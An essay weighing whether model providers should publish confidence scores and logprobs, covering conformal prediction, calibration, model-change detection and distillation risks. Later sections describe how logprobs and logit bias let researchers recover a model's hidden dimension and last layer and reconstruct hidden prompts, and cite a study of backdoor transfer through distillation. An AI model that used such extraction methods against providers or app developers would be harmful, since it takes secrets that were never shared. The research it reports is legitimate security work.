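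With the adaptive score, recalibration made the sets larger, in one case by 75%. *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* (2024) found the same for existing calibration methods in general. But Dabah and Tirer also found that recalibration brought coverage closer to the target for the 5% of classes furthest from it. For the ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, the average gap for these classes shrank from 12.6 to 9.0 points. In contrast to the results on set size, the 2020 paper on PAC confidence sets, a related kind of prediction set, found that calibrated scores gave smaller sets.

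Still, with the method that Singh and colleagues propose, users lose almost nothing by getting raw scores instead of calibrated ones. The result comes from photographs rather than satellite images, but I see no obvious reason for it to reverse on maps.

### What a poor score costs

Poor scores do have a drawback, which is that they can make prediction sets larger. Sadinle and colleagues prove that if the scores were the true class probabilities, keeping every class above a single cut-off would give the smallest possible sets, on average, for a given coverage. Scores that rank classes differently from the true probabilities generally need larger sets to reach the same coverage.

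Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case where the scores are random noise. The method still achieves 90% coverage, but only by including each class 90% of the time regardless of the image. With Dynamic World's nine classes, sets would contain 8.1 classes on average. Singh and colleagues got an average of 2.5 from the real scores, so those scores carry a lot of information.

Accuracy matters too. In Dabah and Tirer's results, the less accurate ImageNet network needed sets about 40% larger than the more accurate one.

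Calibration alone doesn't make prediction sets small. With Pavlovic's calibrated model that answers "cat" every time, a user who wants 90% coverage has to include "not a cat" in the set for every picture, so the sets rule nothing out. The user needs a score that separates easy cases from hard ones, and a badly calibrated score can do that very well.

The strongest reason I can find for publishing uncalibrated scores rather than none is that they let users distinguish between pixels with the same label. On a map without scores, every pixel labelled "shrub and scrub" must get the same prediction set, whatever method the user applies. With scores, a pixel at 0.97 and a pixel at 0.48 get different sets.

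### Thresholds that fit the user's own costs

A label reflects the provider's decision to report the class with the highest score to every user. Many users would decide differently. Singh and colleagues give the examples of wildfires and newly arrived invasive species, where missing a case is far worse than checking a false alarm.

Suppose a visit to a site costs $200 and a missed stand of pines costs $2,000. With calibrated scores, the agency should visit wherever the probability of pine exceeds 0.1. With uncalibrated scores, it can try different cut-offs on its labelled pixels, add up the cost of the visits and missed stands for each, and use the cheapest. The agency can't do either with a map that shows pine only where pine has the highest score.

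An agency that cares about one rare class also can't rely on the overall 90% alone. If pines cover 5% of the district, a method could leave pine out of every set and its sets could still include the correct class 95% of the time. Sadinle and colleagues show a milder version of this with two overlapping classes, one of which makes up 95% of cases. They set a separate threshold for each class, using only labelled cases of that class. Singh and colleagues recommend the same for rare and invasive species. With 19 labelled pine pixels and a tolerated error of 5%, the threshold for pine is the highest of the 19 nonconformity scores.

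For maps of quantities, such as tree height, the user can take the gap between the predicted and the true height at each labelled site, find the threshold as before, and add it to and subtract it from every prediction. This requires only the published heights, not scores. But every interval then has the same width, whether in open savanna or tall forest. To get wider intervals where prediction is harder, the user needs the provider to publish more, such as a low and a high estimate for each pixel. Money can depend on these intervals because some carbon-credit schemes, including the Climate Action Reserve, issue credits for the lower end of the interval rather than the middle, to avoid crediting carbon that may not be there.

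### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Scores also let users decide which cases a person should check. Singh and colleagues suggest that users refer pixels with large sets to a field officer or local expert, then use the corrected labels to improve the model. For invasive pines, an agency could send inspectors to pixels whose sets contain pine along with other classes, since visits there would resolve the most uncertainty.

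OpenAI and Google, the two large language-model providers that later cut back access to logprobs, both once recommended using them to identify uncertain cases. In its 2023 guide, OpenAI suggested tagging news headlines automatically when the top score is high and sending the rest to a reviewer. In the guide's example, GPT-4o mini gave two plain headlines scores of 100%. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with an orchestra, it gave "Art" 97% and "Sports" 1.4%. In 2025, Google suggested flagging a case when the top two logprobs are too close together.

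The OpenAI guide also warns against relying on score thresholds without testing them. When OpenAI asked a model whether an article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace had enough information to answer a question, the model answered "True" with a score of 99.6%, although the article covered the question only in part. The guide advises checking thresholds against labelled examples of the task first, which is roughly what conformal prediction does systematically.

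### Catching silent changes to a model

If a provider swaps the model behind an API, users have to notice the change and then recalibrate. Chauvin and colleagues tracked live endpoints with a one-letter prompt and found that logprobs make such changes cheap to detect.

The researchers also tested the method on models they had altered themselves. They made 58 variants of each of five open-weight models, which had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained some variants for 1 to 512 extra steps, added random noise to the weights of others, and removed a fraction of the weights from others.

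For each comparison, the researchers drew ten responses from the original model and ten from a variant, and computed the average difference in logprobs. To judge whether the difference was larger than chance would produce, they pooled the 20 responses, reshuffled them into two groups of ten many times, and counted how often the groups differed by at least that much. If the reshuffled groups almost never did, the models were probably different.

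They compared the method with two others that use only text. One tracks the model's accuracy on each of 100 algebra questions, and the other compares the wording of longer responses to 25 prompts. The detection score below is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a changed model looks more different from the original than an unchanged one does. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Detection score | 95% interval | Cost per year, sampling hourly |
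|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Wording of responses | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for logprobs and algebra questions overlap, so the study doesn't firmly show that logprobs detect more changes overall. But logprobs are clearly cheaper, by a factor of more than a thousand. They also detected much smaller changes of some kinds. Logprobs reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra questions did so only when about 6% were removed, and the wording test only when half were. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a light form of extra training that barely changes the weights.

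Users can't learn from the test what changed or whether the change matters to them. A provider could also block the test. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made a one-token check impossible there, though OpenAI's own API still allowed one.

A later paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), weakens this part of the case for publishing scores by giving a way to detect model changes nearly as well from text alone. The method uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At the lowest temperature setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two. Even a small change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens disappears from the responses.

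With five such prompts and three responses to each, the method scored 0.9 on detection and cost $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method cost $67 a year and scored 0.88. The researchers found suitable prompts on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They then monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier list for 23 days and detected lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

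Logprobs remain the cheapest way to catch unannounced changes, but monitoring without them costs only $2.20 a year. Outsiders can still monitor most endpoints this way when a provider withholds scores.

### The demand to bring logprobs back

The argument has also reached software developers. In 2026 the technology publisher O'Reilly ran an article on its Radar site, first published in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, about why language models seem unreliable. The article blames the APIs as well as the models, because providers hide the logprobs and the full reasoning, and don't let developers write the start of a response or restrict which tokens the model may use. People who run open-weight models themselves can see and control all of this.

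The author calls the decision to withhold such features "a policy choice, not a technical limitation". This is plainly right about logprobs, because a model has to compute them to produce any text, and for some OpenAI models a single setting decides whether the API returns them. The author's survey of providers is less exact. It lists OpenAI as offering no logprobs for its GPT-5 models, although OpenAI does offer them for requests without reasoning. It lists Google as offering the top 20, although Google withdrew logprobs from Gemini 3. The author also reports that Anthropic has never offered any.

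Providers may have a good reason for choosing to withhold probabilities, and the author accepts that rivals could use richer outputs to train cheap copies of a model. But the article argues that developers who use these models in medicine or law need to see how confident a model is in its answer, and that a provider could put the extra features in a separate, more advanced API. It asks providers to resume returning at least the top 20 logprobs at every step, including during the model's reasoning.

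The top 20 tokens are usually enough for conformal prediction, although the author worries that 20 may be too few for large classification tasks. A token outside the top 20 can't have a probability above 1/21, or about 0.048, because 20 others are at least as likely and the total can't exceed 1. If the user's cut-off is higher than that, the list contains every label that could enter the prediction set. At the district office's cut-off of 0.35, the top two would be enough. The limit matters when a task has hundreds of similar labels and the cut-off falls below 0.048, or when labels span several tokens and the user has to combine scores from more than one step.

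## The case for calibrated probabilities or finished uncertainty estimates

Conformal prediction works with uncalibrated scores, but someone has to collect labelled cases and run the method. Many users will skip that work and read a score of 0.9 as "90% likely to be right". Some researchers therefore want the provider to convert the scores into calibrated probabilities or finished uncertainty estimates. The provider already has validation data, knows how it trained the model, and would have to do the work only once.

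### What happened when BirdNET published raw scores

BirdNET is a free tool from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology and Chemnitz University of Technology that identifies birds by sound. It cuts a recording into three-second segments and gives each segment a "confidence score" between 0 and 1 for every species on the user's list. Symes, Sugai and colleagues (2024) say four times in the first 13 pages of *Acoustic analysis with BirdNET and (almost) no coding* that these scores are not probabilities. BirdNET may be right about one species at a score of 0.25 but rarely right about another below 0.99.

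The score also depends on the user's settings. *Optimisation of passive acoustic bird surveys* describes a "sensitivity" control, adjustable from 0.5 to 1.5, that makes the scores more extreme or more moderate, so two people can get different scores from the same recording.

*Guidelines for appropriate use of BirdNET scores and other detector outputs* (2024) calls the scores "unitless" and recommends two ways to use them. Users can check detections by ear down to a score they choose, or they can convert the scores to probabilities. For the conversion, Symes and colleagues have users export clips across a range of scores, listen to each one, and mark it 1 if the detection is correct or 0 if it is wrong or doubtful. A logistic regression then estimates the probability of a correct detection at each score for the species and location sampled.

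Studies have found very different score cut-offs for a 95% chance that a detection is right. *Circadian rhythms and the use of transfer learning* reports 0.55 for the crested argus, a Vietnamese pheasant, based on 100 detections by a custom version of BirdNET. *Hearing to the Unseen* reports 0.335 for the short-toed treecreeper and 0.247 for the coal tit.

The coal tit figure seems to contain a mistake. A logistic regression has the form

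$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta s$$

where $s$ is the score and $p$ the probability of being right. To find the cut-off, the user sets $p$ to 0.95 and solves for $s$. *Living Together, Singing Together* gives the correct formula, with the scores first converted to log-odds. But *Hearing to the Unseen* puts 0.95 in the place of $s$, and the result, 0.247, is a log-odds and not a score. Solving the printed equation properly gives a cut-off above 2, which no score can reach, so the printed coefficients may be wrong as well. The cut-off may still be roughly right, because every coal tit detection above 0.267 was correct. Still, if published researchers can slip here, a conservation volunteer probably will too, and a provider that did the conversion would remove the risk.

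Many users don't attempt the conversion. According to *Beyond Discrimination* (2026), people who work with BirdNET and Perch, a similar model, often choose their thresholds arbitrarily. *Evaluation of an autonomous acoustic surveying technique for grassland bird communities* notes that some studies count species using one fixed threshold for all, although the same score means different things for different species.

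This is evidence about what practitioners do. It doesn't test how people read a displayed score or show that better numbers would change their decisions. Singh and colleagues expect uncertainty information to reduce over-reliance on poor predictions, but their case studies measure the coverage and size of prediction sets, not how anyone used the maps.

### How training choices move the scores

Guo and colleagues traced overconfidence to training that keeps pushing scores towards 1 even after the network classifies its training examples correctly. But users can't correct for this by lowering every model's scores, because some models are underconfident. Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers*, tested four models on eight sets of recordings. Perch v2 and ConvNeXt were underconfident on average in all eight, and the other two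 were overconfident in most.

Dynamic World's training targets for the true class, about 0.82 for expert labels and 0.73 for the rest, may instead make its scores too low. Google got them by label smoothing, which replaces the usual target of 1 for the true class and 0 for the other classes with

$$t_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,y_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the annotated class and 0 otherwise, $K$ is the number of classes and $\varepsilon$ is the amount of smoothing. Brown and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 for expert annotators and 0.3 for non-experts. With nine classes, the expert target is therefore 0.8 + 0.2/9, and each other class gets about 0.02.

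The network's only input is the image, so it can't adjust its scores for who annotated it. Non-experts annotated about 20,000 of the 24,000 training tiles. If every tile counted equally, the best-fitting score for open water, on which all annotators agree, would be the weighted average of the expert target of 0.82 and the non-expert target of 0.73, or about 0.75. A score of 0.75 could then mean near certainty. Someone who follows Land & Carbon Lab's advice to filter by top score might naturally pick a threshold of 0.9 and discard many of the map's most reliable pixels. Overconfidence raises the scores, and only labelled pixels can show which effect is larger.

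Google also chose its training tiles to balance the classes and weighted pixels to offset the remaining imbalance. This helps a network learn rare classes, but it can inflate their scores. Suppose flooded vegetation makes up half of a training set and 5% of a district. In the training set, a pixel that scores 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1 of being flooded vegetation. In the district, where other land is 19 times as common, the odds fall to 4 to 19, or a probability of 17%.

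A provider knows about all of these choices and can correct for them. Google published its smoothing values, so outsiders can try to do the same, but users of a closed model usually don't have this information.

### What post-training does to a language model's scores

Logprobs give the probability of a particular wording, so researchers need another way to measure a model's confidence in a free-text answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample 50 answers to each question and have another model group them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 give Paris in some form, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%.

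They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and mathematics questions. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size. The researchers think this is because training can easily correct miscalibration. If a model gave 70% to answers that were right 60% of the time, lowering their probability would reduce its training loss, so pre-training should already have made that adjustment. But this works only if the model can predict, before it starts to write, how its answers would be distributed. On hard mathematics problems it often can't do that until it has worked through the steps, and base models that reasoned step by step were poorly calibrated.

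Providers then post-train the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were both better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences between answers. Preference training doesn't penalise misplaced probability in the same way as the earlier training.

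OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is the usual reference for the finding that post-training hurts calibration even when accuracy improves. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report for this finding and adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points to research on reward models, which grade answers during training and often give confident ones higher scores whether or not they are correct.

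Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured the effect on 22,267 factual questions by comparing five open-weight models before and after post-training. They scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The last two columns, calculated from their counts, show how often answers that scored at least 0.95 were correct.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | High scorers correct, base | High scorers correct, post-trained |
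|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 97% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 96% | 77% |

The paper emphasises that wrong answers with high scores became 10 to 35 times as common. That overstates the change, because correct answers with high scores also became 1.7 to 3.6 times as common. The table still gives a good reason not to take the scores literally. If a developer automatically accepted every Qwen3-8B answer that scored at least 0.95, about one in 39 accepted answers would be wrong with the base model and one in four with the post-trained model.

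Huang and colleagues' own counts don't really support their claim that most of the increase in confident errors comes from changes in the models' weights rather than from the chat format. When they gave three post-trained models the same plain prompts as the base models, the increase was 51% of its full size for Mistral-7B, 34% for Qwen3-8B and only 15% for Llama-3-8B. So the format matters a great deal, and a calibration fitted to one style of prompt may fail on another.

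Language-model providers can also use the base model to correct a model's calibration, which users of closed models can't do. *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from the base model to recalibrate the post-trained one without labelled answers, and it describes an earlier method that adjusts the post-trained model's scores until they match the base model's. Providers can also change the training. Huang and colleagues limited how far preference training could push the preferred answer ahead of the alternative, which cut Mistral-7B's confident errors by up to 35% compared with the standard method. The five remedies they tried on finished models removed at most about 8%.

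### Three ways to recalibrate

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression convert scores into better-calibrated probabilities without retraining the model. They are easiest to compare on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a clip contains a given bird. The model produces a logit $z$, and the score is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

Platt scaling divides the logit by a temperature $T$, as temperature scaling does, and then adds a constant $b$, so the new score is

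$$\hat{p} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{z}{T} + b\right)$$

Isotonic regression fits a series of steps to the labelled cases instead of using a formula of this kind. It finds the best-fitting steps that never give a higher raw score a lower probability.

Suppose someone has listened to 500 clips, 100 at each of five scores. These are invented results, with the recalibrated scores that fit them best:

| Raw score | Correct out of 100 | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
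|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 27 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.73 | 38 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.88 | 50 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.98 | 73 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Temperature scaling does poorly here even with its best value, a $T$ of about 6.3. A raw score of 0.5 has a logit of 0, which stays 0 whatever $T$ is, so the method can't correct scores that are consistently too high. Platt scaling fits well with $T = 2$ and $b = -1$. A raw score of 0.88, for example, has a logit of 2, and 2/2 − 1 = 0, which gives a probability of 0.50. A probability of 0.90 requires a raw score of about 0.998.

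Isotonic regression matches these clips exactly, but it would also fit any part of the pattern that was due to luck, so it needs more labelled cases than the other two methods. If the results for 0.73 and 0.88 had been reversed, it would have merged the two groups and given both 0.44, and nobody could tell from the new scores which clips had originally scored higher.

None of the three can add information that the scores lack. *Aggregated time series features* (2024) set a separate BirdNET threshold for each of 61 species. With the scores alone, precision reached at least 90% for only 31% of the species. Adding features from the time series of detections raised that share to 70%. Recalibration also does little for unfamiliar inputs. Akhavan Attar and colleagues point out that a network can give a high score to an image unlike anything it has seen, and that temperature scaling doesn't fix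 this.

### What a provider could publish instead

The smallest change would be to publish recalibrated scores instead of raw ones. Users could then read a score of 0.8 as a roughly 80% chance of being correct, at least on cases similar to those the provider used for recalibration.

A provider could also publish the conformal thresholds that Singh and colleagues propose and have computed for Dynamic World at six confidence levels, from 70% to 95%. Users would still need the scores to apply a threshold, so this proposal adds to the case for publishing scores.

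Finished prediction sets would spare users even that step and would take far less space. The sets only grow as the confidence level rises, so for each pixel a map could record the lowest of the six levels at which each class enters the set. With nine classes, this takes 27 bits per pixel, which fits in four bytes, compared with 72 bytes for Dynamic World's scores.

The equivalent for quantities is an interval. Singh and colleagues produced 95% intervals for tree height across Africa that were 9.3 metres wide on average and generally wider for taller trees. A forester can use an interval such as "between 12 and 21 metres" without knowing any statistics.

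The provider is also best placed to fix the mismatch created by tidying a map's labels but not its scores. Suppose a model gives a lone pixel 0.55 for crops and 0.40 for shrub, and the tidying changes its label to shrub. The highest published score is then for crops, although the map shows shrub. Singh and colleagues advise providers to do such processing before the model runs where possible, or to drop it. In Dynamic World's own images, the label is always the class with the highest score, so there is no mismatch. Users can reintroduce the problem, though, if they combine a month of images by taking each pixel's most common label, because no published score corresponds to the combined result.

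### Why users elsewhere still need the scores

Calibration fitted on one population may not hold for another, and the user's data seldom come from the same population as the provider's. Schwinger and colleagues found that Perch v2's calibration error was 0.9 percentage points across all the test recordings, but ranged from 1.4 to 22.5 points on the individual sets. A provider could truthfully advertise the 0.9-point error and still badly mislead a user at the worst site.

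Schwinger and colleagues also fitted a single temperature on one set of recordings and applied it to the others, as a provider might. For the model AudioProtoPNet, the average gap between score and accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 0.2 on one set and grew from 1.2 points to 12.4 on another. The gap also grew from 6.9 points to 19.8 on the recordings used for the fitting, so distance between sites can't fully explain the increases. The fitting minimised a different measure of error from the one reported, which probably explains some of the increase.

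Calibrating with local labels worked much better. When Platt scaling was fitted separately for each species using labels from the first ten minutes of each set, AudioProtoPNet's average gap was at most 1.2 points on all eight sets. Scores that are too high and too low can cancel out in this average, and ConvNeXt remained about 15 points underconfident on one set even after scaling. Most field teams could label ten minutes of audio, but they also need the model's scores to fit the scaling.

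A language-model provider would find it even harder to choose a population, because people ask a general-purpose model about so many subjects. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models reasoning step by step were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on competition problems, so a single temperature cannot correct both errors.

Overconfident scores can also still help sort answers. In the data from Huang and colleagues, the post-trained Qwen3-8B was right 74% of the time when its score was at least 0.95 and 22% when its score was lower. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, describe research on choosing among several attempts at the same question. Methods whose scores were well calibrated overall were often poor at separating right attempts from wrong ones, so a sharper but overconfident score could be more useful here.

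A provider can help both people who take scores at face value and people with their own labels by publishing Platt-scaled scores along with $T$ and $b$. Anyone can then recover the raw scores, apart from rounding error. Users can't undo isotonic regression where it has merged groups, and they can't recover scores from finished prediction sets. A provider that releases only prediction sets also chooses the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases for everyone, including the agency for which a missed stand of pines costs ten times as much as a wasted visit.

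## The case for withholding scores

When a provider publishes scores for hospitals and land managers, its competitors can also use them to train an imitation of the model. Outsiders have used scores to work out design details that a provider kept secret. Scores can also help someone find out whose records the model was trained on. The severity of these risks depends heavily on the product and on what an attacker could do with the answers alone.

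### What providers have said

Neither OpenAI nor Google seems to have explained publicly why its newest models return fewer logprobs, so most explanations come from outsiders. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) guess that APIs omit scores for most of the vocabulary because sending them all would be expensive, and perhaps also because rivals could use the full set to copy the model.

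Providers have been more open about their reasons for related kinds of secrecy. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cited "the competitive landscape" and safety as reasons for not describing the model. OpenAI also hides the intermediate steps of its reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, extracting those steps can expose information that the final answer leaves out and help others reproduce the model's abilities.

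Keeping a model's reasoning from rivals would be a good reason to withhold logprobs for the hidden steps, because an API returns each logprob alongside its token, and the tokens would reveal the reasoning. It doesn't explain why a model can't return logprobs for the final answer after it has reasoned. OpenAI may worry that those scores would also help rivals, but that is an inference.

### How scores help a rival copy a model

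Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the technique to a 2015 paper by Hinton and colleagues on image classification. AI companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions, and a rival with API access can do the same without permission.

A student that learns from scores tries to match the teacher's whole list of class probabilities. Its training minimises

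$$L = -\sum_{k} p_k \log q_k$$

where $p_k$ is the teacher's probability for class $k$ and $q_k$ is the student's. If the teacher gives only a label, $p_k$ is 1 for that class and 0 for the rest. For the Texas pixel, the label tells the student "shrub and scrub". The scores add that crops were almost as likely and that water was nearly impossible, so a single pixel teaches the student something about all nine classes.

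A rival can sometimes estimate a language model's probabilities without logprobs by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but this is slow. If a token has a probability of 0.44, estimating it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 380 responses, while a single response with logprobs gives the number directly.

Publishing scores could also make copying harder to detect, because a rival could learn as much from far fewer requests, and Anthropic looks for distillers partly by their volume of requests.

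### How much the scores add in practice

*Inherited or Learned?* (2026) compares students that learned from a teacher's text alone with students that also had its logits. The teacher had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, and the researchers measured how much of it the students picked up. Text alone produced 77% of the effect of distillation with logits in a setting with a Qwen model, and 49% in one with a Llama model. Logits therefore increased the effect by about 30% in the first case and roughly doubled it in the second. However, the study measured the transfer of a backdoor, whereas a rival mostly wants to copy skills.

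These students had more scores to learn from than the handful that a commercial API returns. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) trained small language models from scratch on only a teacher's highest scores. With fewer than 25 scores per token, the students did worse than students with no teacher, and they needed about 300 to come close to full distillation. They were also badly calibrated, although the teacher was almost perfectly calibrated. The simple method in this test treats every omitted token as impossible, which makes the student overconfident in the rest. OpenAI and Google have capped the number of scores they return per token at 20. A rival with a better method might still gain something from 20 scores, but these results only weakly support the idea that publishing them lets a rival copy the model.

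*Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a student model can acquire a skill that its teacher learned privately. Nie, Zhu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then tried several ways of passing this improvement on to a copy of the original model. The last column below is calculated from their results.

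| What the student learned from | Share of the improvement recovered | Student's approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's top scores on the problems' text | 12% | 9% |
| All the teacher's scores on the problems' text | 56% | 27% |
| The teacher's worked solutions, as plain text | 96% | 43% |

Training on plain text worked best because the text contained the solutions. The students in the first two rows were trained on the teacher's scores for each token of the problems, but not on its solutions. So the table doesn't measure how much scores would add to worked solutions, the comparison that matters most to a provider. It does show that others can copy nearly all of a skill from a provider's answers even if the provider hides every score. Text also worked better on programming tasks, where students trained on scores recovered about 45% of the teacher's improvement and the student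 trained on text reached the teacher's level.

The experiment made copying easier than usual, because the student started from the same base model as the teacher. A company copying GPT-6 or Claude would not have the base model to start from.

Nie and colleagues also found that, at the positions they sampled, the tokens outside a top-20 list held an average of 17.6% of the probability. A rival can't tell from one list how the model divides that remainder among about 150,000 other tokens.

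### The disputes over copied models

OpenAI publicly voiced suspicions about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model. In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways to get around its access restrictions and harvest its models' outputs.

The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

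Anthropic argues mainly that copying its models is unsafe. It trains Claude to refuse requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and it expects a copy to keep the abilities without the refusals. It also argues that distillation undermines US export controls on advanced chips by giving foreign companies another way to catch up. If Anthropic is right, copying harms the public as well as the company, which makes the case for withholding scores much stronger than a commercial motive would.

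In September 2026, US security agencies backed the companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. However, it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, even though OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

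OpenAI then accused people associated with Moonshot of taking part in a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for that link.

These disputes concern text and reasoning far more than scores. According to O'Reilly, Claude has never returned logprobs, so the three companies got none from their 16 million exchanges. The agencies' three main recommendations, none of which involves logprobs, are to detect suspicious use, subtly alter the responses to suspected distillers, and share intelligence.

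Defences of this kind seem to work fairly well. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures, in which attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also found that student models learned coding and defensive security tasks better from exact reasoning than from summaries. O’Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning and need to see it to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

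A provider could reply that if distillation from text already does this much damage, it has good reason not to make distillation more efficient. That's reasonable, but it supports withholding logprobs only as one minor defence among several.

The defences could also affect honest users who want to measure uncertainty. Anthropic says that signs of distillation include large volumes of repetitive requests aimed at a narrow ability. Someone building a calibration set also sends near-identical requests about one task, though several hundred rather than the tens of thousands Anthropic describes. A large audit might come closer to that number. If a provider quietly altered its responses to an auditor, the auditor's thresholds would be wrong for users who received unaltered responses.

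### What scores reveal about a model's design

Before a language model scores its vocabulary, it condenses everything it has computed into a fixed list of numbers. The length of that list is the model's hidden dimension. The last layer then multiplies the list by a matrix to produce one logit for every token:

$$\mathbf{z} = W\mathbf{g}$$

Here $\mathbf{g}$ is the list, $W$ the matrix and $\mathbf{z}$ the logits. A model might have 4,096 hidden numbers and 100,000 tokens, so those 4,096 numbers determine all 100,000 logits.

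A small invented model shows how scores can reveal a model's internal structure. It has a vocabulary of three tokens and one hidden number $g$, which its last layer multiplies by 2, −1 and 0.5 to produce the logits. A prompt that makes $g$ equal to 1 gives (2, −1, 0.5), and one that makes it 3 gives (6, −3, 1.5). Three logits could fall anywhere in three-dimensional space, but this model's outputs always fall on a single line, so anyone who sees enough of them can tell that there is only one hidden number.

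The same holds in higher dimensions. With 4,096 hidden numbers, at most 4,096 outputs can be independent, and every other output is a combination of those. Counting the independent outputs therefore reveals the hidden dimension. Softmax preserves this structure, so logprobs reveal it too.

Carlini and colleagues checked the method on open models whose hidden dimensions they knew. They got 2,047 for a model whose hidden dimension was 2,048. They then tried the method on five OpenAI models with the company's permission.

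| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. Finlayson and colleagues, who had developed a similar method at the same time, published an estimate of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo, which cost under $1,000 to produce.

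The researchers recovered only a small part of a model. They obtained the last layer only up to an unknown mixing of its hidden numbers, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach earlier layers and no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last one. However, the hidden dimension is a clue to a model's total size, which a competitor might like to know.

The attack required logit bias, a setting that lets developers make chosen tokens more or less likely, as well as logprobs. The APIs returned only a few top scores, and the researchers used logit bias to get the rest. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. OpenAI's API now returns logprobs as they were before any bias was applied, so the setting no longer reveals hidden scores.

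All the attacks that Carlini and colleagues describe need logit bias, but some don't need logprobs. The most efficient attack without logprobs takes 3.7 requests per logit, compared with 0.25 for the most efficient one with logprobs. Withholding logprobs therefore means an attacker needs about 15 times as many requests, whereas removing logit bias stops the attack. A provider worried about these attacks could remove logit bias and keep logprobs, although some developers use logit bias to control what a model writes.

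Finlayson and colleagues consider the leak partly a benefit, because the pattern in a model's outputs is distinctive enough that customers could use it to check which model an API is running. But full scores can also expose the secrets of app developers, who often put instructions they don't want users to see in hidden prompts. Both Chauvin and colleagues and Finlayson and colleagues cite research that used a model's scores to reconstruct such prompts.

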